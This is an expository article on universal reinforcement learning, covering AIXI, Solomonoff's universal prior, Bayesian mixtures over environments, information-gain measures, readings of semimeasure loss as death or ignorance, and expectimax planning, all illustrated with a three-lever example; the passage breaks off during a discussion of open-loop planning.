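# Universal reinforcement learning, the perception-action loop and active inference

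## What a universal agent is and the terms needed to define one

Universal reinforcement learning is the part of artificial intelligence theory that studies how an agent should act when it knows nothing about its environment except that the environment follows some computable rule. A rule is computable if some program could work out the environment's responses, or their probabilities, given enough time and memory. Ordinary reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from a numerical reward, usually makes stronger assumptions, which universal reinforcement learning drops. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes the usual setting as a fully visible Markov decision process, in which the agent sees a state that contains everything that bears on what happens next. The process is usually also ergodic, which means roughly that the agent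 can recover from any mistake.

The standard agent in universal reinforcement learning is AIXI. It starts with a belief over all computable environments that gives simpler ones more weight, updates that belief after everything it perceives, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No program can compute AIXI exactly, so it serves as a theoretical definition rather than a design to build. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all these environments, weighted as AIXI weights them. Other agents can still collect more reward in some individual environments.

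Two other lines of research do without the external reward. Work on intrinsic motivation gives an agent an objective that comes from its own model of the world, such as a drive to learn. Active inference, a theory rooted in neuroscience, treats perceiving and acting as one process of inference. According to *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018), both address much the same question of how an agent should act under minimal assumptions. It is harder to tell whether they also arrive at the same agent, partly because they developed separately.

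### Where the traditions come from

Universal reinforcement learning began with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work on prediction. He considered how an observer who has seen the first bits of a sequence should assign a probability to the next bit being 1. He proposed a universal prior, which gives weight to every program that could have produced the sequence and more weight to shorter programs. The resulting predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever those are computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes this approach as combining Ockham's preference for simple explanations with Epicurus' advice to keep every explanation that still fits.

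Solomonoff's observer does not act on its environment. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) extended the idea to agents whose actions change what they see next. Sequential decision theory already determined the best action for an agent that knows the probabilities governing its environment. Hutter replaced those unknown probabilities with a version of Solomonoff's distribution conditioned on the agent's actions. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls the two parent theories "otherwise unconnected", which suggests that much of the novelty lay in combining them. Hutter followed the paper with a book in 2005. His later survey, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), names the ingredients after Ockham, Epicurus, Turing, Bayes, Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Bellman.

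The concept of intrinsic motivation comes from psychology, where it means doing something for its own satisfactions rather than for a separate result. Biehl and colleagues trace the computational versions through robotics and artificial life. They attribute knowledge seeking, which rewards learning about the world, to Storck and co-workers in 1995; empowerment, which rewards having influence over one's own later sensor values, to Klyubin and co-workers in 2005; and predictive information, which rewards having sensor values that are both varied and predictable, to Ay and co-workers in 2008. Active inference comes from Karl Friston, who presents it as a consequence of his free energy principle, a proposed unified theory of the brain.

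Biehl and colleagues put these approaches into one notation in 2018. They observed that most agents first update their knowledge of what their actions do, then score the possible consequences with an objective function, then select an action. Active inference combines these steps and adds a particular method of approximation. The paper separates the three steps and the approximation so that researchers can swap any of them, and it recovers universal reinforcement learning as a special case with a slightly different way of selecting actions.

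### The cycle of action and percept

The agent and environment take turns. In cycle $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which is everything the agent receives in that cycle. In reinforcement learning the percept has two parts, an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes this as two machines joined by two tapes. Each machine reads what the other writes. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot read, so the agent can learn about the environment only through percepts.

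The record of past cycles is the history,

$$h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}.$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives a probability for each action after every history, written $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. An environment $\nu$ is the matching rule on the other side: it gives the probability of the next percept after every history and action, $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$. Multiplying the two rules through the cycles gives the probability of a whole history when policy $\pi$ meets environment $\nu$:

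$$\nu^\pi(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\,\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k).$$

These formulas contain no states. The environment may well have hidden states, but the agent can condition only on its history. Because that history keeps growing, the agent never encounters the same one twice. A standard learning algorithm can learn how good a state is by returning to it many times, but a universal agent must generalise from one history to another.

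Notation differs between the traditions, which can confuse readers who move between them. Hutter's early papers use $y$ for actions and $x$ for percepts. Biehl and colleagues use $s$ for the percept, which they call a sensor value, and reserve $e$ for the hidden state of the environment. They use $\xi$ for the fixed settings of the agent's prior, whereas in universal reinforcement learning it stands for the agent's averaged prediction.

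### Three levers

A small decision problem illustrates the definitions. An agent pulls one of three levers, A, B or C, in each cycle. It is in one of two environments, neither of which changes while the agent acts.

| Lever | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | shows "steady", pays 0.6 | shows "steady", pays 0.6 |
| B | shows "win", pays 1 | shows "lose", pays 0 |
| C | shows "heads" or "tails" at even odds, pays 0 | shows "heads" or "tails" at even odds, pays 0 |

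Each percept consists of the displayed word and the payment. For every history $h$, $\nu_1(\text{win} \mid h\,\text{B}) = 1$ and $\nu_2(\text{win} \mid h\,\text{B}) = 0$. The agent's prior gives the two environments equal weight, $w_1 = w_2 = \tfrac12$.

This is about as simple as an environment can be, because the response depends only on the lever just pulled. The general definition also allows a lever that gives a reward only after two pulls in a row, or one that stops working permanently in the hundredth cycle. The example shows two kinds of uncertainty: the agent cannot predict lever B because it does not know which environment it is in, and it cannot predict lever C because C is random in both.

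One possible policy is to pull B first, stay with B after "win", and switch permanently to A after "lose". This policy is a rule based on histories rather than a fixed list of pulls, because the second action depends on the first percept.

### Reward, discount, horizon and value

So far, the agent and the environment are both just rules that use the past to assign probabilities to the next symbol. Hutter notes this symmetry and breaks it with the reward, reasoning that humans will be part of the environment and will want to decide what counts as good.

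The use of a single number rests on what Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of one received signal. It is a hypothesis, not a theorem. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces reward with a broad class of utility functions and defines optimal policies for them. Aslanides and colleagues likewise write the agent's objective as a utility $u(h_{1:t})$ of the history so far, with $u(h_{1:t}) = r_t$ for an ordinary agent with an external reward. An intrinsic motivation can replace $u$ without changing the cycle or the agent's beliefs.

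The sum of rewards over an endless life can be infinite, and then it ranks nothing. Hutter's early papers avoid this by giving the agent a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles, which is its horizon. The more common device now is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks each later reward by the same proportion. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from the present history onwards:

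$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right].$$

The optimal value $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value that policies can reach or approach in that environment. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, multiply the sum by $1-\gamma$, which keeps values between 0 and 1 when rewards lie in that range. Aslanides and colleagues leave the factor out. For an agent that pulls A forever with $\gamma = 0.9$, the first convention gives 0.6 and the second gives 6. The factor is the same for every policy, so it does not change how policies rank.

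The policy that tries B first shows how discounting affects value. In environment 1 it receives a reward of 1 in every cycle, so its value is 1 in Kim and Lee's convention. In environment 2 it receives nothing in the first cycle and 0.6 in each cycle after that, so its value is $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$.

A discount factor also roughly determines how far ahead the agent has to look. The effective horizon is the smallest number of cycles after which the remaining share of the total weight is below a chosen tolerance. With a geometric discount, the share left after $H$ cycles is $\gamma^H$, so for a tolerance of 5 per cent the effective horizon is 29 cycles at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 299 cycles at $\gamma = 0.99$. Genewein and colleagues point out that no discounting scheme is uniquely correct for a task without an end. An agent that is optimal under one scheme may be short-sighted under another.

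### Updating a belief over environments

Value as defined so far presupposes a known environment. An agent that does not know its environment can average over a class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidates. It gives each candidate $\nu$ a weight $w_\nu$, its current probability that $\nu$ is the true one, and predicts the next percept with the weighted average, or mixture:

$$\xi(e) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\,\nu(e),$$

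where every term also depends on the history and the latest action. When the percept arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by how well that candidate predicted it, relative to the mixture:

$$w_\nu \;\leftarrow\; w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

If the agent pulls B, the probability of "win" under the mixture is $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac12$. If "win" appears, the weight of environment 1 becomes $\tfrac12 \times 1/\tfrac12 = 1$ and that of environment 2 becomes $\tfrac12 \times 0/\tfrac12 = 0$. If "lose" appears, the weights become 0 and 1 instead. In both cases, the agent knows which environment it is in after one pull.

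Pulling A doesn't change the weights, because both environments gave "steady" a probability of 1. Pulling C doesn't change them either, since after "heads" each weight is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12/\tfrac12 = \tfrac12$.

One percept gives complete certainty in this example only because lever B perfectly distinguishes the two environments. If B showed "win" with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.2 in environment 2, a first "win" would raise the weight of environment 1 only from 0.5 to 0.8. The update rule multiplies each candidate's existing weight, so a candidate that starts with zero weight stays at zero, no matter how much data arrives or how well the candidate would have predicted it.

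The mixture gives a probability for the next percept after every history and action, so it is itself an environment. A policy therefore has a value $V^\pi_\xi$ in the mixture, as it does in $\nu_1$ or $\nu_2$. AIXI is the policy that maximizes this value when the weights come from a universal prior.

### Measuring what the agent learns

Objectives without an external reward usually score information, and three measures from information theory do most of the work. The first is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a probability distribution:

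$$\mathrm{Ent}(w) = -\sum_\nu w_\nu \log w_\nu.$$

The unit of entropy is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. The agent's prior over the two environments has entropy $-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12 = 1$ bit. After the agent pulls B, the entropy is 0.

Relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution $p$ lies from another distribution $q$:

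$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. For the belief after "win" against the belief before, it is $1 \times \log_2(1/\tfrac12) = 1$ bit. The order matters, and swapping the two beliefs makes the result infinite, because the second distribution then rules out something that the first considers possible. Active inference also uses this divergence to measure how far an approximate belief is from the exact one.

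Both measures can score what an agent learns from a single percept, but they can give different results. Aslanides and colleagues define information gain as the entropy of the belief before the percept minus the entropy after it. For example, an agent that gives environment 1 a weight of 0.8 might pull the noisy version of lever B and see a "lose", which brings its belief back to one half on each environment. Its entropy rises from 0.72 bits to 1 bit, so its information gain is about −0.28 bits. The relative entropy of the new belief from the old one is about +0.32 bits, because it is positive whenever the belief changes.

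The disagreement disappears in expectation, before the agent knows which percept will come. The average of either score over the possible percepts is the mutual information between environment and percept, the third measure:

$$I = \sum_e \xi(e)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(w(\cdot \mid e)\,\|\,w\big) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi).$$

Aslanides and colleagues give the right-hand form but use the weights from after the percept. The equality holds only with the weights from before the percept, because each relative entropy on the right already sums over all possible percepts.

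The mutual information is $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 1$ bit for lever B in its original form and 0 for lever A. It is also 0 for lever C, because both environments predict the coin exactly as the mixture does, so each relative entropy is $\log_2 1 = 0$. Yet the percepts from B and C are equally uncertain, each with an entropy of 1 bit. An agent that seeks surprising percepts will therefore find B and C equally attractive, while an agent that seeks information about its environment has no reason to pull C.

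## Choosing the environments the agent considers and its prior over them

The designer of a universal agent first chooses a class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments and the weight each has before the first percept. Bayes' rule never raises a weight from zero, so the agent cannot learn that it is in an environment outside the class. Within the class, the initial weights determine how much evidence the agent needs to favor one environment over another.

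### Weights from program length

A universal Turing machine $U$ is an idealised computer that can imitate every other computer. It reads a program, which is a string of bits, and writes an output. To imitate another machine, it needs a prefix that describes that machine, followed by the machine's own program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length $\ell$ of the shortest program that makes $U$ print it:

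$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million ones in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A typical record of a million coin flips has a complexity of about a million bits, since no program does much better than listing the flips. Similarly, the complexity $K(\nu)$ of an environment $\nu$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies its probabilities. No program can compute $K$ in general, although a search for ever shorter programs approaches it from above.

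The universal prior gives environment $\nu$ the weight $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, so each extra bit of description halves the weight. The programs have to be prefix-free, meaning no valid program is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the weights then add up to at most 1.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, derive these weights from indifference between the two values of each bit. They imagine a closed box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. A binary code might use its first bit to separate vegetables from fruit and a second bit to separate the two fruits. Someone who considers 0 and 1 equally likely for each bit then gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. If the code instead has a separate symbol for each object, indifference between the symbols gives each object 1/3. So indifference determines a prior only after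 someone has chosen a code, which for a universal agent is the machine $U$.

### Solomonoff's prior, without and with actions

Solomonoff's prior $M(x)$ is the probability that $U$ prints a sequence beginning with $x$ when coin flips supply its program:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The star allows for further output after $x$, and the sum runs over minimal programs, which contain just enough bits to print $x$. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) gives a second form of this prior, a mixture of probability assignments $\nu$ with weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$. This form extends easily to agents that act.

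For such agents, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, take $\mathcal{M}$ to be the class of all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can approximate each probability from below, with estimates that never go down. "Chronological" means that a percept does not depend on actions the agent has yet to take. A semimeasure is a probability assignment whose total may fall short of one. The universal mixture over this class is

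$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

The double bar separates the percepts, which have probabilities here, from the actions, which the agent supplies.

Hutter's 2003 introduction to AIXI uses only deterministic programs that turn actions into percepts, and gives each program $q$ the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. These programs can still represent chance, because a random environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. Lever C in the three-lever example, for example, corresponds to a family of programs, each with its own fixed list of heads and tails.

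The two environments in that example differ in a single cell of their table, so their shortest programs have nearly the same length in any ordinary programming language. A universal prior therefore gives them nearly equal weights relative to each other, close to the example's equal weights of one half.

### Dominance and the bound on prediction error

The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

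$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \;\geq\; w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

This property is called dominance, and it holds for every environment in the class and every history. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \;\leq\; -\log_2 \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) + K(\nu).$$

The left side is the mixture's total log loss. A predictor's log loss in one cycle is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the percept that occurred, so a predicted probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. Over a history of any length, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of $\nu$ by at most $K(\nu)$ bits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves the general version for sequences, that the excess is at most $-\log_2 w_\nu$ for any mixture. The three-lever agent reaches this limit exactly. In environment 1, its loss on the first pull of B is $-\log_2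 \tfrac12 = 1$ bit, and it predicts perfectly from then on.

A bound on the error in the probabilities follows in two steps. Suppose that the percepts come from an environment $\mu$ in the class whose probabilities add up to one, and that each percept is 0 or 1. The expected excess log loss in one cycle is the relative entropy between $\mu$'s prediction and the mixture's, and these relative entropies add up to at most $K(\mu)$ bits, or $K(\mu)\ln 2$ nats. By Pinsker's inequality, each of them, in nats, is at least twice the squared difference between the two predicted probabilities. Dividing by two gives Solomonoff's bound:

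$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\big(\xi(1 \mid \text{past}) - \mu(1 \mid \text{past})\big)^2\right] \;\leq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu).$$

The sum is finite even though it has infinitely many terms, so the errors must shrink towards zero. For an environment with a 100-bit description, the sum is at most about 35. The mixture's probability is then off by more than 0.1 in at most about 3,500 cycles on average, however long the run.

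Hutter also reports a bound on mistakes in pure prediction, where guesses do not affect what comes next. If a predictor that knows $\mu$ makes $E$ errors on average, the universal predictor makes at most $2K(\mu)\ln 2 + 2\sqrt{E\,K(\mu)\ln 2}$ more errors. When $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, the bound is about 139 extra errors if $E$ is 0 and about 1,800 if $E$ is 10,000.

These bounds limit the total error but not when the errors occur. Hutter notes in his list of open problems that the probability $M$ gives to a wrong symbol in cycle $t$ stays above roughly $2^{-K(t)}$. For example, a short program can print the expected symbols up to cycle 1,000,000 and then switch, and the prior gives that program some weight. Prediction is therefore worse at cycles whose numbers have short descriptions, even late in a long run.

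The squared-error bound also holds for an agent that acts, but only for the actions it takes. An agent that pulls A forever predicts "steady" perfectly and never learns what B does. Accurate prediction along the agent's own path therefore does not guarantee good actions, and no bound like the one on mistakes holds for acting agents in general.

### How much evidence ten bits require

If the description of environment 2 is 10 bits longer than that of environment 1, the prior odds are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ to 1 in favour of environment 1. To update these odds after some percepts, Bayes' rule multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the percepts in environment 1 divided by their probability in environment 2. The odds become even when the percepts are 1,024 times as probable in environment 2 as in environment 1.

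How long this takes depends on how different the environments look. With the original lever B, one "lose" removes the whole handicap, because "lose" is impossible in environment 1. The mixture gave that percept a probability of only 1/1,025, so the agent's log loss for the cycle is just over 10 bits.

The noisy lever B gives "win" with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.2 in environment 2, so each "lose" multiplies the odds of environment 2 by 4 and each "win" divides them by 4. The odds become even once the agent has seen five more "lose" results than "win" results. If environment 2 is the true one, this takes a little over eight pulls on average, and after about 17 pulls the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favor of environment 2. If the two probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, the agent would need about 350 pulls to reach even odds.

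### Finite classes, computable measures and semimeasures

A finite class is the easiest to work with because a program can carry out every update exactly and equal weights are a natural prior. With equal weights on $N$ environments, the excess log loss is at most $\log_2 N$ bits, or about 20 bits for a million environments. However, a finite class may not contain the true environment. If lever B in the three-lever example showed "win" on the first pull and "lose" on the second, both candidates would give this history a probability of zero. The mixture would too, so Bayes' rule would require a division by zero.

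A larger class contains all computable measures, the computable probability assignments that add up to exactly one. There are infinitely many of them, so their weights cannot all be equal, but they are countable because each has a program that computes it, so a mixture can give every one a positive weight. This mixture dominates every computable measure, but no program can compute it. Sterkenburg shows this with an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor's log loss is then at least one bit on every symbol, so no computable predictor does well on all computable sequences.

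A program also cannot list exactly the programs that define measures, because it would have to decide which programs keep producing output forever. The class of semimeasures avoids this problem by including programs that stop. A program can list this larger class, and the universal mixture over the class is also a member. For sequences, Leike and Hutter describe approximating $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ whenever a program $p$ finishes printing $x$.

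An agent needs the probability of the next percept given the past, which is a ratio of two unconditional probabilities. Approximations to this ratio still converge, but they can move up as well as down, so nobody can tell how close they are to the true value. Functions that can be approximated this way are called limit computable. Leike and Hutter also study the mixture that remains after removing every program with only finite output. For some universal machines, even the unconditional probabilities of this mixture are not limit computable.

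The choice between measures and semimeasures depends on what the definition is for. Sterkenburg argues that anyone who has given up on a computable predictor might as well use the computable measures, which give proper probabilities and are a more natural assumption about the world. He also doubts that limit computability is much use, because someone has to stop the approximation to make an actual prediction, and if a computable rule decides when, the resulting predictor is no longer universal. This is a strong objection to treating the semimeasure version as a usable method, but that version still has an advantage over the other two classes as an ideal for algorithms to approach in the limit.

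Sterkenburg also questions the role of simplicity. The convergence results depend on dominance, which holds for any assignment of positive weights to the whole class. The weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ also limit the harm from a poor choice of weights. Up to a constant factor, they are at least as large as the weights under any other computable scheme, so another scheme can improve the log-loss bound for an environment by only a fixed number of bits.

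### The choice of reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the machine $U$, but the choice of machine is harmless for prediction in the long run. If a second universal machine can imitate $U$ with a prefix of $c$ bits, every description for $U$ becomes one for the second machine that is at most $c$ bits longer. Each weight therefore falls by a factor of at most $2^c$, and the bound on total log loss rises by at most $c$ bits over the agent's whole life. With a 100-bit prefix, the bound on total squared error rises by about 35.

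The choice of universal machine may matter a great deal in the short run. Sterkenburg points out that the difference between two machines can be arbitrarily large for a given sequence. A machine could be designed to give an extremely complicated environment a one-bit program, and the agent would need a lot of data to recover. Hutter calls identifying "natural" universal machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. An agent that acts also chooses which data it sees. Under some priors, it never collects the evidence that would correct it, so it acts badly forever.

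### Missing probability as death

After history $h$ and action $a$, the shortfall of a semimeasure $\nu$ is its semimeasure loss:

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha).$$

The amount by which $\nu$'s percept probabilities fall short of one is the probability that the program behind $\nu$ produces no further percept. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) assigns this probability to an extra symbol outside the normal alphabet, so the probabilities sum to one. The agent still needs a value for that symbol.

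Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the loss as the probability that the agent dies in that cycle. A policy maps histories to actions, so without a new percept it has nothing to act on, and the cycle ends. They prove that every policy keeps the same value if the missing probability instead leads to a permanent state with reward 0. The definition doesn't need to specify this zero, because a history that ends adds no further rewards to the sum.

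The consequences depend on the scale of the rewards. Suppose that the agent knows it is in environment 1, but that each pull of B has a 0.1 chance of ending the interaction before the percept arrives. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and values scaled by $1-\gamma$, the value $V$ of always pulling B satisfies

$$V = 0.9\,(0.1 \times 1 + 0.9\,V),$$

which gives $V \approx 0.47$. Pulling A for ever is worth 0.6, so the agent prefers A. Now subtract 1 from every reward. With ordinary probabilities this would lower every policy's value by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. But the reward after death stays at 0, so B is now worth 0 while A is worth −0.4, and the agent prefers B. More generally, Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative, and seeks it if all rewards are negative.

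An agent that has to learn its environment becomes more confident of survival the longer it lives. Suppose it gives equal weight to the risky environment and to a safe version in which B always shows "win". Each pull it survives multiplies the odds of the risky version by 0.9, so after 20 wins the risky version's weight has fallen to about 11 per cent. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky version, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated probability of death goes to zero along the actions it takes, even if the true risk does not. AIXI may still believe that an untried action is fatal.

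### Missing probability as ignorance

It is unclear whether the loss has much to do with death. It comes from programs that stop producing output, and a program can stop for reasons unrelated to damage to the agent. An agent could also be destroyed without any loss, since its sensors might be modelled as sending blank percepts forever. Sterkenburg makes the related objection that if percepts can encode anything, they can also encode the end of the world. Cole Wyeth, in his post *AIXI with general utility functions*, writes that he does not think the death interpretation has been sufficiently justified.

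Wyeth and Hutter develop an alternative in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025 version). They treat the end of a program's output as a failure to predict. The missing probability then belongs to the possible continuations of the history, but how to divide it among them is unspecified. A semimeasure therefore represents a credal set (a set of probability distributions) containing every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does.

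Such an agent needs a rule for choosing between policies when the distributions in the set disagree. Wyeth and Hutter study the Choquet integral, a form of expected value for probabilities that need not be additive. Here it equals the expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the credal set, so an agent that maximises it chooses the policy with the best worst case. If the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0, the worst continuation gives reward 0 forever, as the death reading assumes, so the Choquet integral and the death reading assign the same value. The two values differ if a constant is added to every reward.

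A third option is Solomonoff's normalisation, which rescales the probabilities of the next percept so that they add up to one. It only raises probabilities, so dominance still holds. The table applies all three options to the risky lever B.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of B, rewards from 0 to 1 | Value of B, all rewards lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with reward 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
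| Ignorance, worst case | 0.47 | −0.53 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 0 |
| *Lever A, for comparison* | *0.6* | *−0.4* |

The agent prefers A on both scales under the worst-case reading, and B on both with normalisation. Its choice depends on where zero is on the scale only under the death reading.

The two readings can also rank actions differently when every reward is positive. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1 every cycle, while a risky one either gives 2 or ends the interaction, with equal probability each cycle. The reward in cycle $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. Under the death reading, the safe action is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3. Under the worst-case reading, the cycles lost when the interaction ends count as the lowest possible reward, 1, so the risky action is worth 4/3.

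When a general utility function replaces reward, interpreting missing probability as the chance of death requires assigning utilities to finite histories too. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history fixes its utility to within any chosen margin. Discounted reward is continuous. Suppose instead that first taking a certain action in cycle $t$ has utility $1 - 1/t$ and never taking it has utility 0. This utility function is not continuous, and no policy is optimal because the agent can always do better by acting one cycle later.

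Wyeth and Hutter's computability result supports the worst-case reading. If the environment and the utility function are both lower semicomputable, and the utility function is also non-negative and continuous, then the optimal worst-case value is lower semicomputable. Under the death reading this can fail, for instance when rewards are negative. The practical gain is small so far, because the known results on approximating AIXI require only limit computability, and conditioning on a history often destroys lower semicomputability anyway. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance alone does not justify planning for the worst case, and they suggest looking for a normalisation with a better philosophical justification.

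## Choosing actions with the AIXI rule

AIXI chooses each action by planning in the mixture $\xi$ as if it were the true environment.

### The rule as a sum over programs and as a policy

For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ cycles, Hutter's 2012 survey writes the rule in one line:

$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\big[r_t+\dots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

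The formula is easiest to read from right to left. For one complete history, made up of the real past and one imagined future, the last sum adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that print exactly that history's percepts when given its actions. A program that would have printed a different past contributes nothing, and this elimination is the only learning in the formula. The bracketed term is the reward collected along the imagined future.

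The remaining operations work backwards through time. The sum over $e_m$ averages over the last percept, and the maximum over $a_m$ picks the best last action given everything before it. The next pair does the same for cycle $m-1$, and so on back to the present, where $\arg\max$ returns the action itself. This alternation of averaging and maximising is called expectimax. The formula does not divide by the total weight of the surviving programs, because doing so would scale every action's score by the same factor.

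The second form defines AIXI as an optimal policy in the mixture:

$$\pi^*_\xi \in \arg\max_\pi V^\pi_\xi, \qquad V^*_\xi(h)=\max_a\sum_e \xi(e\mid ha)\,\big[r+V^*_\xi(hae)\big],$$

with $V^*_\xi = 0$ after cycle $m$. The right-hand equation is the Bellman equation of sequential decision theory, with whole histories in place of states. Choosing the best policy at the outset and working backwards through the tree give the same actions, as Hutter showed for any environment of this kind. The two forms can still differ slightly if one uses program lengths as weights and the other uses $2^{-K(\nu)}$. Those priors agree only up to a constant factor, which could tip a close decision.

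### Actions as interventions

An environment assigns no probabilities to actions, so an action is not evidence for or against that environment. The weights $w_\nu$ change only when a percept arrives, so an agent has the same beliefs whether it is considering lever A or lever B.

There is an alternative, which Hutter mentioned in 2003 and left open: give actions probabilities too, and then condition on them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked this out under the name "joint AIXI". Their motive was that ordinary AIXI relates to its environment as a person relates to a video game, from outside. A real machine is part of the world, and the laws that produce its percepts also produce its actions. In joint AIXI each hypothesis $\nu_i$ therefore predicts the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and an action shifts the weights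 before any percept has come back:

$$w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)}.$$

The three-lever example shows how this can mislead an agent. Suppose that it has one pull left and holds two joint hypotheses with equal weight. Under the first, it is in environment 1 and pulls B with probability 0.9. Under the second, it is in environment 2 and pulls B with probability 0.1. When the agent evaluates B, it conditions on having pulled B, and the weight of environment 1 rises to

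$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9.$$

The agent therefore expects a reward of 0.9 from B and 0.6 from A, and pulls B. But this calculation leads it to pull B in both environments, so the pull is not evidence about which one it is in. If the two environments are equally likely, B's average reward is 0.5, which is 0.1 less than A's. An agent that treats its action as an intervention keeps the weight on each environment at 0.5 and pulls A.

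Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI as following a form of evidential decision theory, which ranks each action by what one would expect after learning that one had taken it. They also found that the joint mixture can fail to learn a very simple environment, in which each percept is a copy of the action. Ordinary $\xi$ includes this environment, so by dominance it learns to predict the copies. For some sequences of actions, the joint mixture never becomes reliably confident that the percept will match the action. A joint hypothesis also has to predict the actions, and it loses weight when it predicts them badly, even if it predicts the percepts well.

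Wyeth and Hutter have shown that the usual convergence guarantee fails for joint AIXI, but not that the agent behaves badly in practice. The action sequences for which it fails are not computable and are chosen by an adversary, and joint AIXI might never produce one itself. Normalising the joint mixture also restores learning in every deterministic environment, though whether it does so in random environments is still an open question.

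### One pull, two pulls and a fixed plan

With one pull left and equal weights, the three levers are worth 0.6, 0.5 and 0. The agent pulls A.

With two pulls left, undiscounted, it has to work out the second pull first. After A or C its belief is unchanged, so its best second pull is A, worth 0.6. After B it knows which environment it is in. If it saw "win", it pulls B again for a reward of 1, and if it saw "lose", it switches to A for 0.6. The value of starting with B is therefore

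$$\tfrac12\,(1+1)+\tfrac12\,(0+0.6)=1.3,$$

against $0.6+0.6=1.2$ for starting with A. So AIXI's rule, applied to this two-environment mixture, pulls B.

This calculation is closed-loop planning: the second action may depend on the first percept. Open-loop planning instead commits to a fixed sequence of actions and averages over percepts only afterwards. In the formula, this means moving every maximum in front of every sum:

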